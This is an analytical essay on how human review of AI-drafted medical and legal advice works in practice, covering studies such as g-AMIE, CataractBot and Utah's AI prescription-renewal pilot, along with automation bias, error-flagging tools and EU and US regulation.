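Suppose the patient with high blood pressure asks a chatbot whether to keep taking amlodipine. If the service holds back advice, she gets none about the tablet until a doctor has reviewed the case. If it answers first, she may take a tablet before any correction arrives. With escalation, a doctor sees the reply only if the software flags it, and with sampling, probably nobody will review it.

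### Holding back the advice

Review after a conversation normally comes too late to stop a bad reply. Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, tested a way around this. Their system, Google's g-AMIE, runs on Gemini 2.0 Flash and keeps medical advice out of the conversation altogether:

1. An AI agent takes the patient's history in a live text chat. It keeps a running list of possible diagnoses, which it uses to choose its next question but doesn't show the patient.
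2. Before each reply goes out, a second agent checks it for individual medical advice, meaning a diagnosis or a recommendation tailored to the patient. If it finds any, it rewrites the reply, with at most three attempts.
3. At the end of the chat, the first agent summarises what the patient said, asks her to correct any mistakes, and tells her that a physician will receive the transcript.
4. A third agent writes a clinical note with a proposed diagnosis and plan, and drafts a message to the patient.
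5. A physician reads the note beside the transcript and edits what she wants to change. She then either sends the message or asks for a follow-up consultation.

The patient doesn't wait for a reviewer between questions, and the physician can do her part hours later. A law clinic could split the work the same way, with a chatbot collecting the facts about an eviction notice and a lawyer sending the advice.

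Vedadi and colleagues tested g-AMIE on 60 scenarios that actors played in text consultations. A group of early-career primary care physicians and a group of nurse practitioners and physician assistants took histories for the same scenarios, under the same ban on giving advice. More experienced physicians then reviewed every case without knowing who had taken the history.

g-AMIE withheld individual advice in 90% of consultations, compared with 91.7% for the nurse practitioners and physician assistants and 71.7% for the early-career physicians. The evaluators found no reply from g-AMIE that definitely broke the rule, but some were borderline, such as a suggestion that a patient keep a more detailed log of blood pressure readings. Only one evaluator judged each consultation on this point. When three people labelled earlier dialogues for advice, their agreement was 80%, so the 90% is approximate.

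A strict ban on tailored recommendations could also be dangerous, because it would seem to stop the system from telling a patient who describes a heart attack to call an ambulance immediately. A real service would need an exception for emergencies, or an alarm that brings in a physician at once.

The reviewing physicians accepted 93.3% of g-AMIE's messages, with or without edits. They spent about 40% less time than physicians in an earlier study had spent on full consultations by text. The saving might be smaller compared with spoken consultations, because typing is slow.

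Their edits improved diagnostic quality in only 4 of the 60 scenarios (6.7%), reduced it in 13 (21.7%) and left it unchanged in 43 (71.7%).

Edits helped more often when a clinician had taken the history, improving the diagnoses in 20% of the early-career physicians' cases. g-AMIE's diagnoses were better to begin with, so they had less room to improve and more room to get worse. Physicians who reviewed CORA's answers had the same problem, changing more answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right.

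But a diagnostic score doesn't measure everything the physicians contributed. They consistently corrected invented details, and their edits tended to improve the follow-up plans. In one note, g-AMIE left out a patient's pain in the upper right abdomen, then treated gallbladder inflammation as less likely because that pain was absent. A reviewer can catch this error by reading the transcript.

The reviewer can't find a symptom in the transcript if the AI never asked about it. g-AMIE covered 64.2% of the warning signs the scenario writers had listed, compared with 40–52% for the two groups of clinicians. A good clinician need not ask about every sign on such a list, but the reviewer still has to notice when an important question is missing. Some of the physicians said in interviews that they wanted more ways to contact the patient directly.

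Vedadi and colleagues caution that actors with constructed cases don't represent a real clinic, and that none of the clinicians had trained to work this way. The comparison therefore probably underestimates what clinicians can do. Alphabet, Google's parent company, funded the study.

### From actors to real patients

In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) tested a related version of AMIE with 100 patients at a Boston clinic between April and November 2025. The system ran on Gemini 2.5 and talked to patients up to five days before an urgent care appointment. Unlike g-AMIE, it told patients about possible diagnoses at the end of the chat. A physician watched every chat by video call and could stop it, so the study tested live monitoring rather than asynchronous oversight.

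No physician stopped any of the 100 chats. This is encouraging, but the true rate of necessary stops could still be as high as 3.6%. The clinic had also excluded patients who were pregnant, had mental health complaints or needed emergency care. In three cases, the supervising physician added something, once to correct AMIE's statement that a past operation was upcoming.

The physicians who later saw these patients were supposed to read AMIE's transcript or summary first. In 16 of the 60 surveys they completed, they said they had not had a chance to. Staff had to email each transcript by hand, so better software might solve much of this. But any system that relies on later review has to allow for some transcripts going unread.

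Under g-AMIE's design, a patient gets no advice if her physician never opens the case. This protects her from a wrong answer but could leave a serious illness untreated. With a service that answers before review, the same patient would have an unchecked answer.

### Answering first and correcting later

CataractBot answers questions about cataract surgery on WhatsApp, using GPT-4 and documents from Sankara Eye Hospital in Bangalore. Microsoft Research India built it with the hospital (Ramjee, Kulkarni and colleagues, *CataractBot*, 2024). The researchers considered holding each answer until an expert had approved it, but hospital staff persuaded them not to because patients who had to wait might call the hospital repeatedly or search online.

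The bot replies in about 12 seconds and marks the answer with a question mark. The question and answer go to the surgeon, or to a patient coordinator if they concern scheduling or insurance. If the surgeon taps "Yes" to confirm that the answer is accurate and complete, the question mark becomes a green tick and the patient gets a notification. If she taps "No", a red cross appears and the patient gets a message to wait for a correction. The surgeon types what is wrong, however briefly, and GPT-4 combines her comment with the original answer. The patient then receives the revised answer with a green tick.

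Nobody reads that combined answer before it goes out. The designers chose this to save the surgeons a second check, but a green tick can therefore appear on text no surgeon has seen. Sachdeva, Ramjee and colleagues (2024), in *Learnings from a Large-Scale Deployment*, later examined 60 of these combined answers and found that GPT-4 had incorporated the correction properly in every one. With a sample this small, the true failure rate could still be as high as 6%.

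The pilot ran from November 2023 to January 2024 with 49 patients and relatives, and verification took an average of 163 minutes. Many users didn't mind the wait because they had asked during an idle moment and went back to what they were doing. One relative said the patient needed eye drops every two hours, so an answer about the drops was useless if it took longer than that.

Sachdeva and colleagues then followed 318 users for 24 weeks. The average delay was almost the same, at 160 minutes. Experts marked 76% of 1,797 answers as accurate and complete, and 18% as inaccurate or incomplete. Nearly half of the rejected answers only told the user that the bot didn't know, so about 10% of all answers gave information that experts found wrong or incomplete. Most corrections added missing information. The researchers found only five hallucinations, such as a claim that a patient's test reports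 had already gone to the surgical team.

A correction only prevents harm if it arrives before the user acts. If experts catch a share *d* of the harmful answers, and a share *t* of those corrections arrive in time, then

$$\text{share of harm prevented} = d \times t$$

If doctors catch 80% of harmful answers but half of the patients have already acted on the answer by the time the correction arrives, review prevents only 40% of the harm. That may be acceptable for a question about exercising next week, but not for one about sudden loss of vision.

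Sachdeva and colleagues didn't measure *d*. One doctor in the pilot said each question took her about 15 to 20 seconds, which is enough for a familiar question but leaves little time to look anything up. Doctors also disagreed about what was correct. One approved an answer that patients could wash their hair 10 days after surgery, and another changed it to two weeks. Both versions entered the bot's knowledge base, and the bot then gave patients either one.

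Corrections added to the knowledge base could improve later answers. The share of answers that experts approved rose from 66% in the first four weeks to 85% in the last four. The same process can spread a reviewer's mistake. In the pilot, a senior surgeon approved a hospital phone number with an extra digit, and the bot gave it to three people before anyone fixed it.

Experts never checked the answers to 25% of the logistics questions, compared with 1% of the medical questions. They skipped the logistics answers mostly on the busy day before surgery. Answers about one patient's schedule couldn't go into the knowledge base, so writing them didn't reduce the coordinators' future work.

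A service with enough staff can shorten the delay. Vedadi and colleagues describe Mo, a chatbot from the telehealth company Alan. A general practitioner has to rate each of Mo's replies within 15 minutes and can edit the reply or take over the chat. Alan keeps high-risk conversations away from Mo, which makes sense because 15 minutes is too long for a patient with chest pain to wait.

### Sending only the risky replies to a person

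With escalation, software selects which replies a person reviews. It can base the choice on a confidence score. For example, the system can generate several answers to the same question, measure how often they agree, and escalate the reply if agreement falls below a threshold. Alternatively, a second model can read the user's message and the draft reply and rate how much harm a mistake could do.

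A selector can improve safety even though it leaves most replies unreviewed. Suppose 30 of 1,000 replies are harmful. If a person reviews all 1,000 and catches a third of the harmful ones, 20 remain. If the selector instead escalates 100 replies, including 21 of the 30 harmful ones, and the reviewer catches 80% of those 21, about 13 remain.

The reviewer might catch 80% because she has more time for each reply, and because 21% of the replies she sees are harmful instead of 3%. The experiments on visual search suggest that people find more errors when errors are common. But the 80% is an assumption, and she could still defer to a plausible draft.

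The comparison depends mainly on the selector. If it finds a share *s* of the harmful replies, the reviewer catches a share *d*ₑ of those, and full review would catch a share *d*ᶠ of all harmful replies, escalation does better when

$$s \times d_e > d_f$$

With the figures above, *s* has to exceed 0.333 / 0.8, or about 42%.

| Harmful replies the selector finds | Harmful replies that remain |
|---|---|
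| 90% | 8 |
| 70% | 13 |
| 42% | 20, the same as full review |
| 20% | 25 |
| 10%, as with random selection | 28 |

If full review caught 60% of harmful replies instead of a third, the selector would have to find 75% of them to do better. Escalation is therefore less attractive where people review well, and may be a mistake there.

The selector also limits how much a better reviewer can help. In the example with 70%, 9 of the 13 remaining harmful replies never reached a person, so even a perfect reviewer would not catch them. The service could escalate more replies, but the reviewer would then have less time for each.

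Selectors probably miss some of the same errors that people miss. The amlodipine draft follows from the medication list, so repeated drafts would agree and the confidence score would be high. A second model that saw only the same list would have no basis for flagging the error. A cruder rule, such as escalating every reply about a prescription drug, would catch the draft but also send the doctor many harmless replies.

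Some services send a question to a person only when the AI can't answer it. Vedadi and colleagues describe ASHABot, a chatbot for community health workers in India. It passes questions it can't answer to nurse-midwives, who vote on an answer. This fills gaps in what the bot can answer, but doesn't catch its wrong answers.

### How well Utah's AI picks out difficult cases

In a Utah pilot that began in January 2026, an AI system from the health technology company Doctronic assesses requests to renew prescriptions for chronic conditions. It checks for warning signs and drug interactions, and refers a case to a clinician when it finds something unusual or its assessment is uncertain (Medical Economics, 2026).

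For the first phase, physicians reviewed every case, including those the AI would have renewed. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports the results after five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. It escalated the other 28%, and physicians considered 31% of those escalations too cautious. For every 1,000 requests, that gives:

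| AI's decision | Physician agreed | Physician disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Renew | 655 | 65, where she wanted more information |
| Escalate | 193 | 87, where she saw no need to escalate |

Physicians thought 258 of the 1,000 requests needed more than a simple renewal, and the AI had escalated 193 of them, or 75%. Escalating the same total number of requests at random would have caught 28%. The 65 requests the AI missed would have gone straight to a pharmacy without review. Those renewals wouldn't necessarily have been harmful, since the physician often wanted something like a confirmatory lab result and might have renewed the prescription after seeing it.

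The 75% is probably too high, because the physicians were reviewing the AI's recommendation and may have deferred to it. They also judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. If that information was out of date, as in the amlodipine example, the physician and the AI could agree and both be wrong.

### Reviewing fewer cases over time

Utah designed the pilot to reduce physician review in stages. According to HLTH (2026), clinicians review the first 250 refills, then a 10% sample, and later only those selected for random audits. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* and Medical Economics report that the 250 threshold applies to each class of drug. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) instead describes it as the first 250 patients.

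Separate thresholds make sense, since good results with blood pressure tablets are weak evidence about antidepressants. But 250 reviews can't rule out rare errors. If physicians found no errors in 250 renewals, the true error rate could be as high as 1.5%, which would mean 150 wrong renewals in the next 10,000. If a dangerous error happened once in 1,000 renewals, there would be a 78% chance that none appeared in the first 250.

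Reviewing a 10% sample is much better for finding common problems than rare ones. Suppose 10 of 10,000 renewals are dangerous. The sample would include one on average, with a 35% chance of including none. If reviewers also miss two thirds of the dangerous renewals they see, the chance of finding none rises to 71%.

Sampling also does little for the patients whose renewals are wrong, because most of them are outside the sample and the rest may already have their tablets. Its main use is to measure the error rate and detect changes in it, which requires a random sample. If physicians reviewed only the cases the AI escalated, they would learn nothing about the renewals it wrongly approved.

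The sample size should depend on how quickly the service needs to detect a change in the error rate. If a software update raised the rate from 1% to 3%, a clinic that audited 10 renewals a week would expect an error about every three weeks instead of every ten, and might need months to distinguish the change from bad luck. A clinic that audited 200 a week would expect six errors a week instead of two and would probably notice within a few weeks.

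Physicians were still reviewing every refill in July 2026, although the company expected to move to full automation soon, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The published results therefore describe an AI under full review and don't show what happens when most renewals go out unchecked.

### Should some tasks have no individual review?

State and federal laws don't normally allow an AI to renew prescriptions on its own. The Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that Utah waived its requirements for the pilot and that the US Food and Drug Administration has signalled it doesn't plan to intervene.

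The argument for the waiver is that renewals are repetitive and mostly routine, while physicians' time is scarce. Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says in its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* that delegating renewals could reduce clinicians' workload and help patients get their medication without interruption. A patient could run out of blood pressure tablets while her request waits for review.

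The task is also narrow. The AI can't start a new prescription, change a treatment plan or handle controlled substances, and the pilot excludes injectable drugs. Patients the AI doesn't clear can have a free video visit with a physician.

The cost-benefit rule for checks gives this argument some support. If 1% of renewals are wrong, a reviewer catches a third of them, and a wrong renewal does as much harm as losing 500 minutes of work, each review is worth less than 2 minutes of work. Opening the patient's record could take longer. The evidence that physicians sometimes make a good AI's output worse also supports the argument.

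Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz, a physician, told Politico that the company's AI is "infinitely safer than a human doctor", according to Becker's Hospital Review. The company also told regulators that its AI matched physicians' treatment plans in 99.2% of 500 urgent care cases, but it reviewed those cases itself, and urgent care is a different task from renewing prescriptions. In the pilot, physicians disagreed with 9% of the AI's recommended renewals.

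Critics reply that renewals are less routine than they look. Daniel Aaron, a physician and legal scholar at the University of Utah, told Straight Arrow News' *Paging Dr. Algorithm* that a patient who comes for a renewal may mention a headache or a rash, and the clinician has to judge whether the drug caused it. The amlodipine patient's swollen ankles are an example of such a side effect. In April 2026, Utah's Medical Licensing Board asked the state to suspend the pilot, arguing that renewals require physicians to reassess the patient.

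An AI can ask about side effects, and may do so more reliably than a hurried physician. It is less clear whether it can interpret the answers without an examination or a full record. Utah's AI office considered in its *Policy Memorandum* (2026) whether the pilot should require access to the patient's health record. Access would help with errors that a reviewer can't see from the AI's summary, as long as the record is up to date.

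An AI's errors can also be more alike than people's errors. If one physician misunderstands a drug interaction, her own patients are at risk, but the same flaw in the AI could affect every patient in the state who takes both drugs. The flaw is easier to fix once someone finds it, so audits matter more when nobody reviews individual cases.

The arrangement could also spread to riskier tasks. Michelle Mello of Stanford warns, according to TechTarget, that once people have accepted an AI system, its vendor may be able to change it significantly with less scrutiny. She also says the contract is unclear about who is responsible for injuries. Eric Bressman of the University of Pennsylvania argues that AI systems that prescribe should need a licence, as doctors do.

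The case for skipping review is therefore stronger for some drugs than for others. A state could let the AI renew low-risk drugs by itself and still require a physician to review renewals of drugs that need regular blood tests.

Researchers could test which drugs belong in which group by randomly assigning renewal requests to be handled with or without a physician's review, then comparing how many patients missed doses, had side effects or ended up in hospital. This would be a better test than measuring how often the AI agrees with physicians, which can't show who is right when they disagree.

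## What helps reviewers catch more errors?

A reviewer could catch every error by rejecting every draft, so a measure that raises the detection rate must also avoid making reviewers reject correct drafts. Suppose 50 of 1,000 drafted replies to patients are wrong, and a warning banner raises the share of these errors a doctor catches from 40% to 60%. If the banner also raises the share of correct drafts she rejects from 1% to 5%, she catches 10 more errors but rejects 38 more correct drafts. Replacing those drafts takes extra time, and it also harms patients if her own replies are worse.

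Few studies report both rates. Some give one score for all cases, and others only survey people's trust in the tool, which can rise while they miss more errors.

### A traffic light beside the advice

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested two accuracy cues in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. Seventy-two physicians with AI training worked through six vignettes and could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, three of which contained planted errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on medical benchmarks, along with a numeric rating and a traffic light for each recommendation. That group scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% CI 1.4 to 13.9).

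The score covers all six cases, so it doesn't show whether the cues made physicians better at telling right advice from wrong. If the whole gain came from the three flawed cases, physicians scored about 15 points higher on those. If the cues also made them doubt correct advice and score 5 points lower on the other three, the gain on the flawed cases would be about 20 points. The difference matters to hospitals because correct advice is much more common in practice than it was in the trial.

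According to the trial's entry on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, the researchers planned to set the light by averaging confidence ratings for the recommendation from Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1. The light would be red if the average was below ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy, orange if it was higher but below 100%, and green only at 100%. GPT-5.1 would therefore help rate advice that came from ChatGPT-5.1.

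This could make the light look better in the trial than it would in a clinic. GPT-5.1 has a good chance of spotting an error that a researcher inserts, because the error probably conflicts with what the model would have written. It may be less likely to spot its own mistakes.

An inaccurate warning system could do harm, because reviewers may check less carefully when they see no warning. Suppose a doctor catches 40% of wrong drafts without warnings. With the system, she catches 70% of the wrong drafts it flags but only 20% of those it misses.

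| Share of wrong drafts marked red | Share of wrong drafts she catches |
|---|---|
| 80% | 60% |
| 60% | 50% |
| 40% | 40%, the same as without a light |
| 20% | 30% |

The drop to 20% is an assumption, but there is some reason to expect a drop, because readers in the mammography pilot found far fewer of the cancers that the AI had failed to mark. Qazi's group planned to compare results by the colour of the light, which would help to show whether the same happens with LLM advice.

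The share of warnings that are false also depends on how many drafts are wrong. Suppose the light turns red for 90% of wrong drafts and 10% of correct ones. When half of the drafts are wrong, as in the trial, 90% of red lights mark a wrong draft. When 2% are wrong, only about 16% do, and a doctor who finds no error in five out of six flagged drafts might start to ignore the light.

The trial can't show how much the benchmark figure contributed, because the same physicians saw both cues. An older study of a non-LLM machine-learning model suggests that such information can reassure people without informing them. *Evaluating Physician-AI Interaction for Cancer Management* (Hussain, 2024) showed physicians the model's predictions for 12 synthetic cases of multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. After reading disclosures about the model's quality, the physicians rated it as more reliable, but most couldn't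 describe the validation procedures they had just read about.

### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

A reviewer who forms her own view first has something to compare with the AI's answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this idea in *To Trust or to Think* as a form of "cognitive forcing", a term from medicine for steps that interrupt quick judgements and make people think. In an experiment with 199 people, they compared three cognitive forcing designs, including one in which people had to answer before they saw the AI's suggestion, with simpler designs that just showed the suggestion and an explanation. Cognitive forcing reduced overreliance on the AI, but people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced it most. It also helped people who enjoy effortful thinking more than those who don't.

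*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a study led from Columbia University, tested whether it matters when physicians see AI advice. In the study, 153 primary care physicians each diagnosed skin conditions from 12 images with predictions from an image classifier. Some also saw an explanation written by GPT-4V. In half of the design, physicians saw the AI's suggestion first, and in the other half they gave their own diagnosis first.

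A physician counted as deferential if all of their correct answers were on images where the AI was right. Among physicians who saw LLM explanations, the deferential share was 19 percentage points higher when the AI answered before they did. In Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, lead author Orson Xu calls this "particularly strong deference". The evidence for physicians is weaker than his description suggests, because the study split them among eight conditions. Each condition had about 19 physicians, so a 19-point difference is about four people.

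The definition also makes it hard to tell whether physicians deferred to the AI or the images were simply difficult. Without AI, physicians' first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time. The AI was wrong on two or three of each physician's images, and with 11.5% accuracy, about three quarters of physicians would get none of those right even if they ignored the AI. Wrong AI predictions barely lowered physicians' accuracy, but this is weak evidence of resilience because their accuracy was already so low.

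Final accuracy did not differ between the two orders, for physicians or for the 623 lay people in a companion experiment. But these averages combine cases where the AI was right with cases where it was wrong. The paper reports that when the AI was wrong, both groups did worse if they saw its output first.

Everett and colleagues found some advantages to showing clinicians the AI's analysis of a case before they gave their own. In their trial, 27 clinicians saw the AI's analysis first, and 43 answered first and then revised. For both groups, the AI, a customised GPT-4, could also summarise where it and the clinician agreed and disagreed, and comment on each diagnosis. Overall scores were 85% with the AI first and 82% with the AI second, a difference that could easily be chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps alone, clinicians scored 8.9 points higher with the AI first (confidence interval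 1.1 to 16).

This result doesn't contradict the case for an independent judgement. Everett and colleagues planted no errors, and the AI scored 87% by itself, so clinicians who deferred to it would usually have gained. Answering first should help mainly when the AI's advice is bad.

When clinicians answer first, their answers can also influence the AI's. In a sample of 58 cases, Everett and colleagues found that the AI's supposedly independent list included all three of the clinician's diagnoses in 48% of cases when the clinician had gone first, compared with 3% when the AI had. In the clinician-first cases, the AI had received the clinician's answer with instructions to disregard it. A clinic that wants an independent second opinion should therefore withhold the clinician's answer from the AI until the AI has given its own.

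Reviewers who answer before seeing the AI's advice can still be misled by it. The physicians in the CORA study always answered first, yet they gave up a right answer in about a third of the cases where the AI was wrong.

The main drawback of having clinicians answer before the AI is the added time. Clinicians in the trial by Everett and colleagues took 688 seconds per case when they answered first and 631 when the AI did. This difference could be due to chance, but it grew to 92 seconds and became statistically significant when the researchers excluded six clinicians who had not followed the procedure.

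A doctor who writes a full reply before opening the AI draft has already done the work that the draft was supposed to save, which could cancel the benefit of using AI. Writing down only the main point takes less time. In the earlier example, where drafts save a doctor 45 seconds per message, a 30-second note would still leave her with a saving of 15 seconds. If she wrote a note only for the quarter of messages that mention a symptom or a drug, it would take about 8 seconds per message, averaged over all messages.

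For the patient with high blood pressure, the doctor might write "off amlodipine since last week, needs something else". The contradiction between her note and the draft would then be hard to miss. But this works only if she remembers the change or opens the visit note first, so the form might need to ask what the patient is taking now. In *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Zewe describes a similar proposal for diagnosis, in which the user gives a hypothesis and the AI then suggests other conditions to consider.

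### Checking one claim at a time

Atomic fact-checking splits a long answer into small claims that each make sense alone, then has software check each claim against a source. A reviewer looking for false claims can then go straight to the ones that failed. Vladika, Domres and colleagues (2025) applied this method to medical questions in *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering through Atomic Fact Checking*.

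*Atomic Fact-Checking Increases Clinician Trust in Large Language Model Recommendations for Oncology* (Adams, Marx and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial of the method with 356 clinicians. The trial measured trust, which matters for whether oncologists will use such a tool but isn't evidence that they catch more errors. To show that, a trial would have to include wrong recommendations and find that the fact-checks lowered clinicians' trust in those while raising it in correct ones.

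The method can also miss errors that depend on how claims fit together. *MedSNIP* (2026) gives an example in which splitting one clinical judgement into three or four claims separates the evidence from its interpretation and caveats, and proposes checking related clauses together instead. The advice in the amlodipine draft is wrong, even though its claims that 150 over 95 is somewhat high, that amlodipine lowers blood pressure and that the tablet is on the patient's medication list are all true. Omissions are even harder to catch with this method, because a missing warning produces no claim to check.

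The software that checks an AI's claims is often another LLM. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) warns that if people treat such a verifier as ground truth, its mistakes carry over unnoticed into every later result. A reviewer who reads only the claims that failed the check will likewise miss any false claim that passed.

### Putting the source beside the claim

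An interface can also show each claim beside the sentence that supports it and leave the judgement to the reviewer, who then doesn't have to search a long guideline or record. This helps with errors such as a misdescribed court decision, where most of the checking time goes to finding and reading the source.

To help a reviewer check a claim, a tool first has to find the sentence in the source that supports it. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) tested whether LLMs could support their answers to clinical questions with exact quotations. Software checked that each quotation appeared word for word in the source, and an LLM judged whether the quotations fully supported the claim. The best systems, including GPT-5.4, provided quotations that passed both checks for around 75% of claims. At that rate, a reviewer would still have to investigate about five claims herself in an answer with 20.

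Visible sources can mislead reviewers too, since physicians in the CORA study often gave up a right answer when a source seemed to support the AI's wrong one. But the same study suggests a good use for sources. Chanda and colleagues had three physicians rate the sources for each of 192 questions. When most of the three saw support for CORA's answer, CORA was right 92.9% of the time, compared with 65.8% when they didn't. These percentages imply the following counts:

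| Physicians' majority view of the sources | Questions | CORA wrong |
|---|---|---|
| At least one supports the answer | 154 | 11 |
| None supports it | 38 | 13 |

A reviewer who investigated only the answers without support would look closely at a fifth of the questions and encounter 13 of the 24 wrong answers. Missing support is therefore a useful warning, but the other 11 wrong answers appeared to have support, so its presence is a poor reason to stop checking. The reviewer would also have to judge the support herself, and one busy physician may do this less well than three.

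*Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes an interface for producing reports to patients with chronic diseases. Qwen3-8B drafts each section, and the physician sees it beside a chart of the patient's data. Three physicians reviewed 24 reports and changed about 8% of the text on average. They did not report saving time compared with writing by hand, because they still felt they had to verify everything. The researchers planted no errors, so the physicians may have edited little because the drafts were good or because they missed problems.

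*Enhancing clinicians' trust in large language models via transparent source attribution* (2026) describes a randomized evaluation of UroBot, a urology chatbot that shows references and previews of the source text. As with atomic fact-checking, the goal given in the title is to increase trust, which would be harmful if clinicians also trusted wrong answers more.

The AI's reasoning can also give a reviewer something to check. *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy* reports an experiment in which 101 US radiologists each diagnosed 20 cases. Step-by-step reasoning improved their accuracy most, while a list of possible diagnoses made them more likely to follow wrong advice, possibly because radiologists can find a faulty step in a chain of reasoning but see only plausible answers in a list.

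Explanations seem to be a safer aid for experts than for lay people. In the experiment by Xu and colleagues, lay people judged whether moles were cancerous. Wrong AI predictions lowered their accuracy by 14.6 points without an explanation and by 21.1 points with one from an LLM. A clinic that lets patients check AI advice shouldn't assume that a clear explanation makes them better reviewers.

### What citation checkers leave to the lawyer

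Law has an advantage here because software can do part of the four-step check of a citation without an LLM.

| Question | What software can do | What remains for the lawyer |
|---|---|---|
| Does the case exist? | Compare the name, volume and page with a database | Investigate citations that the database lacks |
| Does the quotation appear in it? | Search the opinion for the exact words | Check whether they come from the court, a dissent or a party's argument |
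| Does the case support the point? | Have an LLM compare the claim with the opinion | Read the opinion, since the LLM can be wrong |
| Is it still good law? | List and flag later decisions | Decide whether they affect this point |

These checks rarely lead a lawyer to reject a correct citation, because she can resolve a false alarm by finding the case. If a database lacked 5% of real cases, a brief with 20 genuine citations would produce one false alarm on average, which is little extra work compared with the benefit of catching an invented case.

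Invented cases and false quotations made up 73% of the errors in the LawDistrict analysis. Lookups and text searches could in principle have caught most of these, but they would have done little to catch misrepresentations of real cases.

A report that lists no problems may also make a lawyer less likely to read the cited opinions. If the report showed which of the four checks the software performed on each citation, the remaining checks would be harder to overlook.

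### Planting errors on purpose

Airports deal with the rarity of real threats partly by using threat image projection, software that adds a picture of a gun or bomb to the X-ray of a real bag. The screener then learns whether she spotted it, and the airport gets a record of how many of these images she catches.

A clinic could do the same with AI drafts by occasionally changing a dose or removing a warning. If the doctor missed the error and pressed send, the software would have to stop the message, show it to her and restore the original draft. A law firm could also plant a false citation in a draft, as long as it removed the citation before filing.

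Planting errors in drafts would give reviewers feedback they normally lack. In the puzzle experiments by Shaw and Nave, feedback combined with pay made people reject more wrong advice. Planting errors would also make errors less rare, but this may not help much by itself. If 1% of drafts contain a real error and the clinic plants errors in another 2%, 97% of the drafts a reviewer sees are still correct.

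Planted errors would also let a clinic measure its detection rate, which edit counts and satisfaction surveys can't do. If each doctor reviews 200 drafts a week and one in 50 contains a planted error, each doctor gets 4 tests a week. Estimating one doctor's detection rate to within about 10 percentage points would take 100 tests, or 25 weeks. A group of 25 doctors would complete 100 tests in a week.

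Errors planted to test reviewers have to resemble real ones. If a clinic plants mostly wrong doses, doctors may get better at checking doses but not at noticing a missing question about chest pain. An outdated record is especially hard to simulate because the software would have to alter the medication list the doctor sees, which could be dangerous if she used that list for anything else. Doctors who expect tests may also start to reject correct drafts, so the clinic should track those rejections.

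Biro's and Qazi's groups planted errors in LLM output to measure how physicians handle it, but only in single sessions. They did not test whether planting errors regularly would keep physicians alert over months of ordinary work.

### What training achieves alone

There is little evidence that training helps reviewers catch more errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* found that wrong advice from GPT-4o lowered physicians' scores even after they had taken a 20-hour course. The later nudge trial required participants to have at least 10 hours of training on LLMs, including practice in evaluating their output, according to its ClinicalTrials.Veeva entry. The traffic light and benchmark figure still raised their scores, so the training had left room for improvement.

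Neither trial had an untrained group, so training may still have prevented some errors. Cusacovich and colleagues cite research suggesting that LLM support helps physicians more when they also receive AI training. That finding concerns overall performance, which could improve because physicians write better prompts or accept more correct advice, even if they catch no more errors.

Practice on cases may help reviewers more than a lecture on hallucinations, which can teach a doctor that errors exist but not which drafts contain them. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot in which second-year medical students had a lecture on AI's capabilities and limitations, then did an exercise using a chatbot. If instructors included both right and wrong AI advice in such an exercise and told students afterwards which was which, students could learn whether they tend to trust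 the AI too much or too little.

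## Who is responsible when the reviewer misses an error?

Suppose the doctor approves the amlodipine draft and the patient starts taking the tablet again. The doctor didn't check the visit note, the hospital gave the model an outdated medication list, and the developer sold a tool that produces confident-sounding advice from incomplete records. Current rules on human review deal mostly with whether a person could have caught such an error, and much less with who is liable when that person misses it.

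### What European and US regulators require

The EU's AI Act requires developers to design systems it classes as high-risk so that people can oversee them effectively, according to the European Commission's *Article 14*, which gives the text as amended in July 2026. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. Developers must also enable them to "remain aware" of automation bias.

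These duties don't apply yet. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 moved the start date for standalone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to National Law Review. For AI built into products such as medical devices, the duties start on 2 August 2028, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026). A tool that drafts replies to patients will fall under Article 14 only if it counts as high-risk, for example as part of a medical device. Employers already have to support AI literacy among their staff.

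The trial with AI-trained physicians in Pakistan suggests that reviewers can be aware of automation bias and still fail to resist it. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act, by focusing on developers, doesn't adequately address how design and context cause the bias. A developer can put a warning on the screen, but the hospital decides how many drafts a doctor has to review in an hour.

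Article 14 requires two competent people to separately verify a match made by remote biometric identification, such as a face matched in a crowd, before anyone acts on it. Exceptions are possible for policing and border control. Article 14 does not require this for medical advice.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses the possibility of review to decide which software it regulates as a medical device. Its current guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), dates from 29 January and replaced a version issued three weeks earlier. Software escapes device regulation if it meets four criteria:

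1. It doesn't analyse medical images or signals.
2. It works from medical information, such as symptoms, test results or guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional's decisions instead of replacing her judgement.
4. It lets her independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that she doesn't rely primarily on the software.

For the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends that developers explain in plain language how the software works, what data it uses and how well it performed in testing. It also recommends that the software flag missing or unexpected patient data. Such a flag wouldn't expose the amlodipine error, because the tablet is on the list and the entry looks normal.

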